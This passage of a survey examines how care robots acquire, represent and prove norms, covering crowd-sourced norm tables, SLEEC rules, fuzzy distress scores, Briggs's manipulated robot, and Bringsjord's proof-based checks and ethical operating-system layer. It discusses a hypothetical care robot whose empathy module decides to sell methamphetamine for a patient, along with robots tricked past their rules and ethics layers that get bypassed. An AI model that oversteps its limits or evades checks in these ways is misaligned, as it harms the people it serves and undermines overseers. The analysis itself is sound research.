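| Linear temporal logic | Alechina: which sequences of states comply | Alechina: a formula separates violating runs from compliant ones | Sistla and Clarke: PSPACE-complete | *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*: norms for planning agents |
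| Graded norms | Malle and colleagues: strength of demand from 0 to 1, with an interval | Malle and colleagues: a cost that rises with the strength of the norm | Malle and colleagues: a format for norms, without a proof system | Malle and colleagues: a proposal for future agents |
| Belief-dependent logic of 2026 | Engesser and Ciabattoni: norms that depend on beliefs and on other norms | Engesser and Ciabattoni: breaking the fallback duty as well adds to the cost | Engesser and Ciabattoni: NP-complete without beliefs, conjectured PSPACE-complete with them | Engesser and Ciabattoni: a worked example of a car, with no implementation yet |

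## Where the norms come from and how a robot knows which apply

In the examples so far, the overseers already knew the rule and only had to write it down. But many of the norms a care robot needs are customs that few homes have put in a manual, such as knocking before entering a bedroom and speaking quietly at night. Researchers have tried to collect norms by questioning ordinary people, by working through situations with experts, and by writing programs that learn from verdicts, answers or sentences. The robot then has to use its sensors to work out which of the stored norms apply, and if it gets this wrong, it can take the wrong action even when the rule itself is correct.

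### Asking the community

Malle and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a robot could learn norms just by watching people. People who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. Common behaviour may also reflect a shared preference instead of a norm. A program that infers rewards from classroom behaviour could classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking rules that apply only to pupils. Disapproval is a clearer signal, but it follows a violation, so it is a bad way to learn norms about medication. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of norms and letting it learn the rest.

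To see what such a set might contain, they showed people everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and asked which prescriptions applied there. Of the norms people stated, 95 per cent applied to only one scene. Prevalence fell quickly, from 94 per cent for the most common prescription or prohibition in a scene to 21 per cent for the eighth most common. These figures seem to measure how many people named a norm, which may differ from how many obey it.

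Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, describe two experiments of this kind in more detail. In the first, 80 people on an online work platform each saw pictures of four out of eight scenes, including a library, a beach, a restaurant and a cave. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is either "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then merged answers with the same meaning, such as "read" and "read books". Depending on the scene, people gave an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms each, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

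For each scene, the researchers took the ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions that the most people had named. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5 per cent) appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 (46 per cent) of the 80 prohibitions. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies to prescriptions but not to prohibitions. It is probably also partly due to the choice of scenes, since a cave and a restaurant have less in common than a hospital's corridor and its patient rooms.

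In the second experiment, 100 people had to recognise norms instead of producing them. Each participant saw a scene and 14 actions, and pressed a key to say whether each action applied. Half the actions were top norms for that scene and half came from other scenes. People accepted more than nine in ten of the scene's own prescriptions, but also about half of those from other scenes. The difference was even smaller for prohibitions, and people took longer to answer.

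Malle and colleagues conclude that norms were very specific to context in both experiments. The norms people volunteered were, but the recognition results support a weaker claim, because many norms apply in places where nobody thinks to mention them. For example, few people asked about a beach would write "do not steal", though stealing is forbidden there. A robot that stored only the norms people volunteer for a bedroom would lack the prohibitions that apply in every room, and the overseers would have to add those separately.

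The 2020 method stores the answers in a Starting Norm Base, a table of contexts and actions. Each entry gives the force of a norm, from −1 for the strongest ban to +1 for the strongest duty. Most entries stay empty, and the robot treats those actions as irrelevant to the context. The table doesn't distinguish between entries that are empty because the community has no view and those that are empty because nobody mentioned the norm. For a nursing robot, the designers would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people affected.

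People then correct the table by playing a Norm-Learning Game. The program receives a task, such as taking Ms Jones's medication to her room, and proposes a plan. A player can point out that it has mistaken the context, ranked two actions wrongly, or missed a norm. In one example, which closely resembles the medication rule, a robot that picks up pain medication needs the chief physician's permission. Because the game takes place in text or virtual reality, a robot can learn a prohibition by proposing an action that breaks it. In 2020 this was still a design, and the full method had not been tested.

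### Asking experts: SLEEC rules

Experts can supply rules for situations that a passer-by would not think of in 60 seconds. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a procedure for writing SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the field start from general principles, list what the robot can do, and draft a rule. They then look for conflicts and refine the rule until they have resolved them. Under one resulting rule, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If an undressed user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway.

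In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate such rules into classical logic, the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Most of the difficulty lies in "unless". They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "A unless B" only as "if not B, then A". For example, someone who says "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" can add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome, so the sentence doesn't imply that she misses the meeting when she is there. Adding "in which case C" to "A unless B" adds "if B, then C" to the translation.

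With several exceptions in a row, each instruction applies when every condition up to its own holds and the next exception does not. For the curtain rule, let a stand for "the user asks for open curtains", d for "the user is dressed" and h for "the user is highly distressed". The possible duties are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why). The rule becomes three formulas:

- a ∧ d → o
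- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, n and s follow but o does not. The translation is short, growing at most with the square of the original rule's length.

These formulas contain no deontic operator. The letters o and n are ordinary variables, so nothing in the logic connects a duty to open with a duty not to open, and two rules that impose both do not contradict each other. A consistency check on such rules always passes, because making every duty true satisfies them, so it cannot reveal the conflict. To find it, the designer has to add ¬(o ∧ n) and test the rules in the situations where they might clash.

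Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so every known general method can take exponential time in the worst case. They prove this by using the rules to express 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a collection of clauses of the form "x or y or z" can all be true together. Each clause becomes the rule "if not x then z, unless y", with no duty attached to the exception. A fast method that worked for all SLEEC rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

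This should be less of a problem for a care robot than it sounds. Troquard and colleagues identify a special case that takes only polynomial time, in which every condition is a negated variable and every duty is a variable without negation. The curtain rule fits this case if the variables are defined as "no request", "dressed" and "not highly distressed", because its conditions are then the negations of those variables. If the robot already has all the facts in the conditions, it only has to look up which formula applies. Hard cases arise only when facts are missing or when the conclusions of some rules serve as conditions for others.

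Missing facts cause a different problem in the implementations. Troquard and colleagues wrote the curtain rule in Prolog and in answer set programming, two kinds of logic programming for which software already exists on robot platforms. Both programs treat the user as not dressed whenever there is no record that she is dressed. If she asks for open curtains and the camera has failed, the classical formulas yield neither o nor n, but the programs conclude that the curtains must stay closed and that the robot must tell her she is undressed. Closed curtains may be a sensible default, but the programs also treat every user without a distress reading as calm, which is harder to defend.

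### Vague conditions

The exception for "highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, and neither does "undressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, handle both with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a value and sets a threshold. In their example, a top has a value of 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8, so the user counts as dressed in a top and trousers but not in a hat and one sock.

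Distress takes more steps. The robot measures blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and converts each reading into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high". It also converts the user's age into degrees of "young", "middle-aged" and "old". A table of rules assigns a distress level to each combination, for example high distress to an old user with three high readings. A rule counts only as strongly as its weakest condition. Low, medium and high distress have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the final score is their average, weighted by the strength of the rules behind them. (Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 rules, but four inputs with three levels each give 81 combinations, and each needs only one outcome.)

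If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains when the distress score is above 0.6. In the worked example the score is 0.635, which Assadi and Inverardi interpret as high distress because the high region dominates above 0.6. Their averaging formula doesn't support this. If only medium and high rules apply, the high rules have 45 per cent of the weight at a score of 0.635, and the score passes 0.6 once they have more than a third. A threshold of 0.65, where the high rules reach half the weight, would have matched the stated reason. The choice between 0.6 and 0.65 determines whether some undressed people are exposed to the street, so the overseers should understand this when they set the threshold.

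Assadi and Inverardi present the method as a way to resolve "soft" dilemmas, in this case between the user's privacy on one side and her wishes and health on the other. I think this overstates what the fuzzy part does, because the original rule had already settled the dilemma by ranking high distress above privacy. The score only determines whether the user counts as highly distressed, and a fever or a brisk walk could raise some of the same readings. They illustrate the method with this one case and report no trial on a robot.

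### Principles from judged cases

Ethicists sometimes agree on what to do in particular cases without having a rule that explains their agreement. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used a program to find the rule from such cases. They chose a medical dilemma in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and promoting the patient's welfare.

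No duty always overrides the others, so the Andersons needed a principle for weighing them. For each possible action in a case, they give the program a row of numbers recording how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because he wrongly believes he is allergic to it, and the infection could kill him. Trying again to persuade him might score slightly badly on autonomy and very well on harm and welfare, while accepting the refusal would score the other way round. The Andersons also give the program the ethicists' verdict on each case. The program then finds a principle using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples, and refines it when further cases require it.

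Unlike a neural network trained on the same verdicts, the program produces a principle that people can read and dispute. But the method depends on a consensus among ethicists. The Andersons assumed one for their cases, based on published discussions, and medicine has more consensus than most fields. Their demonstration covered one type of dilemma with two possible actions and started from numbers somebody had already assigned. A robot at the bedside would have to judge whether the patient understands the consequences and whether pain or medication is affecting his decision. The Andersons set that task aside as a separate problem.

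### Learning from answers that may be wrong

A robot can also learn norms by asking people. Their answers may differ, so Sarathy, Scheutz, Malle and others proposed a format in 2017 that records how well the evidence supports a norm. Each norm states that action A is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in context C, and has an interval [α, β] attached. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows some of the weight to support neither a claim nor its negation. The lower number α is the weight of evidence for the norm, and β is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them is the weight that supports neither side. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1].

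Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. For example, a nurse says that the robot may enter a room during the doctor's round, and we give her word a weight of 0.6. The interval is now [0.6, 1]. A porter says that it may not, and we give his word a weight of 0.5. This leaves 0.4 of the nurse's weight and 0.5 of the porter's uncommitted. Multiplying the weights gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for entering, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 against entering, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 uncommitted. The other 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 falls on the impossible case in which both are right. Dempster's rule discards this part and divides the others by the remaining 0.7. The new interval is about [0.43, 0.71], which is uncertain enough that the robot should ask a third person.

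In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used this format on a physical robot, the humanoid service robot Pepper. They drove it through ten locations on a university campus (bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens). At each stop, Pepper filmed the room, guessed its type, and asked the experimenter for the correct answer. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether particular actions were permitted there. The six actions included talking loudly, walking, and "watch", meaning capturing images for processing. A first answer set the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no, and further answers adjusted it.

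The finished table has 30 entries, one for each action in each type of room. Six are empty, six have an interval of width 0.5, and 18 show complete certainty. Ten stops with three questions each allow at most 30 answers, and each of the six wider intervals needed at least two, so each of the 18 certain entries must rest on a single answer from one person. This contradicts the theory, in which a single answer should leave the most room for doubt. Complete certainty would also block later learning under Dempster's rule, which cannot combine a certain yes with a certain no. All the weight would be contradictory, and the rule would have to divide by zero.

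Better starting weights would fix this. A more serious limit is that Pepper collected the norms but didn't use them, because Ayub and Wagner left reasoning about actions to future work. The experiment shows that a robot can fill a norm base by asking questions, and that learning the scene takes about a minute per location. It doesn't test whether the answers would make the robot behave well.

### From sentences to formulas

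Yes-or-no questions only cover actions already on the robot's list. It could learn more from ordinary sentences. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that extracts a "norm frame" from a sentence, with separate slots for parts of the norm such as its context. The paper's example is eating on a bus. The system can keep evidence about how people evaluate the action separate from evidence about how common it is, so it doesn't confuse a strong demand with a widespread habit. It uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from each new sentence with what it already has. Because a direct instruction supports exactly one value, the calculation comes close to ordinary probability.

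Language models can now draft such frames, or formulas in the notations of the previous section, from a page of a hospital manual. This makes norms much easier to write, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. The curtain rule, for example, can be mistranslated in several ways. Its English version uses "tells" first to mean "asks" and later to mean "says to", so a translator who uses one symbol for both changes the rule.

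Experts can make such mistakes too. Assadi and Inverardi argue that using Quine's "unless", which amounts to an inclusive "or", as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)". They replace it with a chain of the form "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ keeps its original meaning, "the user asks for open curtains", this chain opens the curtains for everyone who asks, dressed or not, without checking the exceptions. Their own version of the curtain rule avoids this error because they changed the first condition to "the user is dressed", but a language model that applied the general pattern mechanically would make it.

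Formal notation at least makes such mistakes easy to look for. The curtain rule has three yes-or-no facts and therefore eight situations, and a nurse can check the verdict in each of them without reading any logic. With 20 facts there are more than a million situations. The designers could then have two translations made independently and let a solver search for a situation in which they disagree. Any situation it finds goes to the overseers, who decide which translation matches what they meant. (If both translations contain the same mistake, the solver finds nothing.)

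### Recognising the context

A robot can't apply even a correct formula until it can assign values to the formula's symbols. Malle and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The robot can collect clues until one context, such as "patient's room", is likely enough, and then activate all the norms for that context. Or it can let single features activate norms directly, so that a closed door activates "knock" in any building. The second method doesn't require the robot to identify the context, but it relies on the right features appearing together.

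The 2020 method by Malle and colleagues starts with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a nurses' break room, which a neural network recognises from photos or video. The type of room alone is too coarse, because a nursing robot also has to distinguish a patient's room with a visitor in it from the same room with a doctor or with the patient alone. In a patient's room, the robot should be quiet, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication. Each refinement is an exception to a broader norm, much like an "unless" in a SLEEC rule, and adds something for the sensors to detect.

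In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not yet do this. Programs had become good at classifying objects, but they could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as a certain person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain place. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can now describe who is doing what in many ordinary photographs. But the designers of a norm system also need to know how often the model wrongly reports "the patient consents" or "the user is dressed" in the robot's building and at night, because a fluent description does not show how likely it is to be wrong.

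Their advice to make the task smaller is still useful. A robot that works only in a nursing home meets a limited number of contexts, and its designers can list reliable signs of each. Norms can also help identify the context. If a few objects in view activate norms that usually occur together in a patient's room, the robot can guess that it is in one and look for a bed to confirm this. This saves time, although a robot that searches mainly for confirmation may hold on to a wrong first guess.

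Pepper was right at four of the five locations that belonged to a new type of room, and at four of the five that belonged to a type it already knew. A wrong guess can lead it to apply the wrong norms. Its table of norms permits loud talk only in the kitchen, so if it mistook a library for a kitchen, it would treat loud talk as permitted there. The table also forbids capturing images in the bathroom, but Pepper recognises a bathroom by capturing images, so it has to break the norm to find out that the norm applies. A designer could avoid this by putting a sign or a radio beacon at the door, which is also a much more reliable way to identify a room than a camera.

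### Wrong and manipulated inputs

Even flawless reasoning would not solve this problem. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), imagines a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner and a single rule: it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The room contains several towers, and the red one belongs to someone who is absent. When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot obeys and knocks the tower down, because nobody gave it a rule connecting "go straight" with that result.

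Adding the missing rule doesn't protect against other tricks. The red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. Every new ability, such as throwing things or repainting the cans, adds more ways to cause the forbidden result indirectly. If the designers try to cover them all, the robot spends its time calculating consequences that don't matter. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which effects of an action are relevant without examining them all.

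A dishonest operator can also manipulate a robot by lying to it. Briggs's first talking robot believes whatever it hears, so the operator can tell it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. The second model trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, but the operator can still claim that the owner has given him the red tower, which a camera can't check. The third model stops believing the operator as soon as he orders something forbidden. It resists deception, but it is useless to an honest person who has mixed up two towers, because it won't believe the explanation.

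Briggs concludes that the robot needs to infer what people believe and intend, and suggests that it ask them. If the operator says "go straight", the robot can reply that this would destroy the red tower, and an honest operator will withdraw the order. To show bad intent, the robot would have to establish that the operator knows the rule, knows what the command will do, and still wants it. Briggs admits that this approach is weak because the robot must judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own statements. He points to research on a similar problem in medicine, where doctors have to decide whether a patient who asks for painkillers is in pain or addicted.

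His robots are hypothetical, but his argument is sound. A proof that an action is permissible shows that the verdict follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are true. The objection is weaker against formal norm systems in particular, because people can deceive a learned controller just as well, and a formal system can at least record which false statement led to the decision. The designers can also restrict what counts as evidence. In the medication rule, "permission" could mean a signed entry in the supervisor's own record, so nothing the patient says could create it. Pain is different, because the robot has only the patient's word, her face and a few bodily signs to go by.

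## Proving that an action is permissible before it is performed

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, proposed a very strict way to make a robot act on the norms that apply, in which the robot performs an action only after software has proved that the action is permissible. The group has worked on the idea since 2005, mostly in simulation and occasionally on small humanoid robots.

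### The method

In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic of what agents ought to do in Athena, a system that checks proofs mechanically. They used natural deduction, which works much as mathematicians do, by making a supposition and drawing out its consequences. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, and hardly anyone can read the proofs it produces. This matters because the group wants overseers to be able to follow each proof.

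A year later, Bringsjord and colleagues described a method that doesn't depend on a particular logic. The overseers choose an ethical code, and somebody translates it into formulas and adds a description of the robot's workplace. Engineers then program the logic's rules of inference. To answer a question, a theorem prover looks for a proof, while a model finder looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Either result settles the question, but if neither program succeeds, the overseers take over with an interactive proof system.

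The method is meant to guarantee that the robot takes only permissible actions and that it performs every obligatory action, except where duties tie or conflict. Without the second guarantee, a robot could often satisfy the first by doing nothing.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof justifies more trust in a robot than testing does. A robot that has passed every test can still fail later, whereas a proof covers every situation that the formulas describe. A physical robot gains this advantage only if its program and sensors match the formulas.

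### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Their example is set in a hospital in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in extreme pain that only a very costly drug can control. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money. These actions appear in the formulas as "term" and "delay".

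There are four candidate codes. Below, ⊖R1 P means "R1 ought to see to it that P", and ΔR1 P means "R1 sees to it that P".

- **J**, a harsh utilitarian code: ⊖R1 term
- **O**, closer to common sense: ⊖R2 ¬delay
- **J★**: everything in J, and also ⊖R2 delay
- **O★**: everything in O, and also ⊖R1 ¬term

(The paper's English version of J★ gives the duty to delay the drug to R1, while the formula gives it to R2.)

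Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes with symbols, to avoid suggesting that only a utilitarian could use the method. The best outcome, written +!!, is that neither robot does harm. It is bad if only the drug is late (−), worse if only the life support ends (−!), and worst if both happen (−!!). For each code, the software then tries to prove that the best outcome will come about. For O★ the proof runs as follows:

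| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O★ | supposed |
| 2 | O | line 1, because O★ includes O |
| 3 | ⊖R2 ¬delay | line 2 |
| 4 | ⊖R1 ¬term | line 1 |
| 5 | ΔR2 ¬delay | line 3, assuming that R2 does its duty |
| 6 | ΔR1 ¬term | line 4, assuming that R1 does its duty |
| 7 | +!! | lines 5 and 6, and the ranking of outcomes |

The other three queries fail:

| Code | What the robots do if they obey it | Outcomes still possible | Can the software prove the best outcome? |
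|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | −! or −!! | No |
| O | R2 gives the drug on time | −! or +!! | No |
| J★ | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | −!! | No |
| O★ | R1 continues life support and R2 gives the drug on time | +!! | Yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome is attainable only under O★. The queries support a slightly weaker claim, that only O★ guarantees it. Under O, both patients may be fine, but only if R1 happens not to end the life support. The weaker result is still useful, because O looks humane and an overseer could easily miss that it leaves H1 unprotected.

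Lines 5 and 6 rest on the assumption that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has the obligation, so the assumption is ⊖⊖P → ΔP. In Horty's logic, every obligation is stringent, not just especially serious ones. This is because what an agent ought to do at a given moment is the same whichever action it then chooses, and the logic counts anything that holds whichever action the agent chooses as something the agent ought to see to. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that the robots always do what they ought to do.

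So the example proves something about the codes, on the premise that the robots obey them. None of the queries tests whether a particular action is permissible. They help overseers compare codes before the robots start work, which is different from checking each action as it comes up.

### Three limits its designers named

Bringsjord and colleagues end by describing three problems with their method. The first is that it makes no provision for violated duties. The group was still trying to adapt logics that avoid Chisholm's paradox.

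The second problem is speed, because more expressive logics usually take longer to reason with. Even Asimov's first law needs a richer logic than the hospital example, since it has to cover all robots, all humans and every kind of harm. The number of formulas is a poor guide to speed, because a few dozen formulas in a rich logic can take longer to reason with than a very large store of simple facts. Bringsjord and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic because they estimated that the ethical code, the general truths and the description of the workplace would total at most about four million formulas, and they cited work from 2004 as evidence that machines could already reason over sets of that size fast enough.

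Third, the method is useless if nobody can state a code. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English. The advice is sensible, but a clearly stated code can still contain conflicts, as the care robot's does.

### A calculus with beliefs and intentions

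Horty's logic cannot express what an agent knows, believes or intends, which a robot often needs to reason about when it works with people. The group therefore developed the deontic cognitive event calculus. It builds on the event calculus, a standard set of axioms about how events start or end fluents, which are facts that can change, such as "the patient is asleep". It adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention, perception, communication and obligation, each tied to an agent and a time. It can express, for example, "the robot knows at noon that the nurse believes that the supervisor has agreed". The obligation operator also specifies the situation in which the duty applies.

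Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explain why ordinary first-order logic can't adequately represent what an agent knows. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", so the agent both knows and doesn't know that the killer is Moe.

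ShadowProver replaces each statement about knowledge, belief or duty with a single letter, so that nothing inside the statement can change, and passes the result to a fast first-order prover. It then applies the special rules for the knowledge, belief and duty operators and repeats the process. This improves on two alternatives. Treating the operators as predicates is fast but leads to contradictions, while encoding the whole proof system in first-order logic is accurate but can be extremely slow.

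The extra expressive power has a serious drawback, because first-order logic, unlike Horty's logic, is undecidable. If a proof exists, a suitable prover will eventually find it, but if none exists, the prover may run forever. The 2006 method used a model finder to confirm that a conclusion did not follow, but the new calculus by design avoids reasoning with models and defines each operator only by its rules of inference. A robot that has found no proof of a prohibition may therefore be unable to tell whether the action is allowed or the prover needs more time.

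### Demonstrations on robots

The group's best-known demonstration on physical robots is a test of self-consciousness based on a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes the 2015 test on three Naos, which are small humanoid robots. The robots have the information that some pills make whoever takes them unable to speak and that others are placebos. A tap on the head stands in for swallowing a pill, and the experimenters have secretly muted two of the robots. A person then asks the robots which pill they received.

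Each robot sends the question to a prover for the calculus, finds no proof, and tries to say "I don't know." Only one robot can still speak, and it hears itself. It adds the fact that it spoke to its knowledge, queries the prover again, and derives that it did not get the dumbing pill, because the pill would have prevented it from speaking. It then announces that it knows the answer.

The robots in this test have no norms to follow. Bringsjord and his co-authors regard self-consciousness as a requirement for moral competence, but the more useful result for norm systems is that a physical robot can send a question to a prover, add something it has just heard to its premises, and act on the new answer during a conversation.

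An earlier demonstration, on akrasia, or weakness of will, did involve norms. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the definition from the original 2014 paper. An agent is akratic if it believes it ought to do one thing but desires another, knows it can't do both, and does the second because its desire overrides its belief. It must also believe afterwards that it should have done the first. The 2014 paper reports a demonstration on two real robots tempted to break the principles of just war. The group, which calls itself the RAIR Lab, describes the case of a robot that has taken an enemy soldier prisoner and might want to hurt him. The robot has to work out that hurting him would be akratic.

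The lab also built a simulation of a robot that must treat every injured soldier but finds two and has only one medical kit. The software recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit. If half a kit satisfies both duties well enough, the robot divides it. Otherwise, it chooses between the soldiers. This improves on a system that derives a contradiction and stops, but it requires a measure of when half a kit is enough, which obligation and prohibition alone cannot provide.

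### An ethical check in the operating system

If the check is an optional add-on, the robot can act without it. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) illustrates the danger with a story about a company that runs care robots for the dying. Because of a worldwide financial collapse, robots no longer have their expensive logic-based controls, and the company installs an empathy module from another firm. One robot cares for a poor man who will leave behind a six-year-old daughter. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the module concludes that the robot should do the same.

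Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want every robot operating system to include an "ethical substrate", a layer between the sensors and motors and all higher-level software. This layer would have to approve every planned action and, ideally, every change to the installed software. Each module, including any that uses a neural network, would come with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a set of formulas describing its knowledge and abilities. The substrate would combine all these lists with the robot's own knowledge and search for a contradiction.

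Their worked example shows why the modules have to be checked together. The empathy module requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs. Another module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot knows that it must give him money to meet this need, that it must first have money to give, and that it can get money only by selling drugs. Selling drugs is illegal, and illegal acts are forbidden. Each module passes a check on its own, but once the substrate combines them, a standard theorem prover finds the contradiction.

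The formulas list "take care of needs" as a fact as well as a duty, so obedience is again one of the premises. A more practical difficulty is resolving the contradiction once it is found. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest either rejecting the new module or making the smallest change that restores consistency, measured for example by the number of formulas added, deleted or altered. But deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the duty to meet the patient's needs, so the overseers would have to mark some norms as unchangeable. The check also requires accurate descriptions of the modules, and producing one for a neural network may be the hardest part.

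The group's own system didn't meet this requirement. In a project with Tufts and Brown universities, funded by the US Navy's research office, the group added four layers of ethical reasoning to DIARC, a robot control architecture from Scheutz's laboratory. The first layer does fast, shallow checks, the second compares the situation with past cases, the third uses the calculus, and the fourth reasons about what would have happened otherwise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that DIARC uses these layers only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged, so an action that looks harmless can bypass them. The order to go straight in Briggs's soda can example could bypass them for this reason.

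Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and three co-authors returned to the subject in 2018 with "Ethical Operating Systems", a chapter in *Reflections on Programming Systems*. The operating system may still be too high a level to keep the ethical controls secure. The 2015 paper describes a scenario in which terrorists steal a military robot and remove its ethical software, and thieves with that much skill could probably replace the operating system too. The group has since proposed putting the controls into hardware that nobody can alter.

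### The doctrine of double effect

The group's most detailed work on automated ethics is its 2017 version of the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because many people's judgements follow it, whatever their ethical outlook. They break it into clauses, and an action has to satisfy all of them.

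| Clause | How the software tests it |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | The prover finds no prohibition |
| The good outweighs the bad by more than a set amount | The program simulates events and adds up the values of the effects |
| The agent intends the good effects | The prover derives an intention to bring about at least one of them |
| The agent intends none of the bad effects | The prover finds no such intention |
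| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | The program removes everything involved in the bad effect and sees whether the good effect still occurs |
| The agent would rather not have had to act | No test, because this needs difficult reasoning about situations that did not occur |

(The printed formula for the first clause has an extra "not" in front of the obligation operator. Taken literally, it would let through actions that are provably forbidden.)

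The 2006 method required a proof that an action was permissible, but two of the clauses here require only that the prover find nothing against it. If the designers forget to write down a prohibition, the first clause is satisfied.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the software on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people on a track. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it, which kills him. Each death has a value of −1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Both actions pass the second clause because each kills one person and saves two.

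The scenarios differ only in the clause about means. If the software removes the third person from the first scenario, the switch still saves the other two, so his death is a side effect. If it removes him from the second, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means. The software therefore allows the switch and forbids the push, which matches most people's judgment.

| Scenario | Formulas | Simulation without the action | Simulation with the action | Test of the clause about means |
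|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s |

The prohibition and intention clauses took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. This is fast enough for a robot deciding whether to give a tablet but far too slow for one about to hit somebody. Each scenario also has fewer than 40 formulas, far fewer than four million, and involves no uncertainty.

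The intention clauses are a weaker test than they seem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the agent an explicit duty to save the two people on the track. A rule of the calculus turns a duty that the agent has, and believes it has, into an intention. No formula gives the agent a duty to kill the third person, so the software finds no intention to do so.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test for means becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object, as they usually do in medicine. Suppose a painkiller relieves a patient's pain but also makes her drowsy. To check whether the drowsiness is a means to the relief, the software removes every formula that mentions the patient. No formula about her relief remains, so the software counts the drowsiness as a means and forbids the painkiller. It would forbid almost any treatment with side effects for the same reason.

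The doctrine could also be used to check existing systems, but the checker would need to know what each system intends and what it treats as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other satisfies the doctrine. Because the cars behave identically, no test of behaviour alone could distinguish them. Asking a system about its intentions would make the check depend on its honesty. The need to know intentions is a serious obstacle to checking today's learned controllers, because designers cannot directly read what their controllers intend.

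### Later applications

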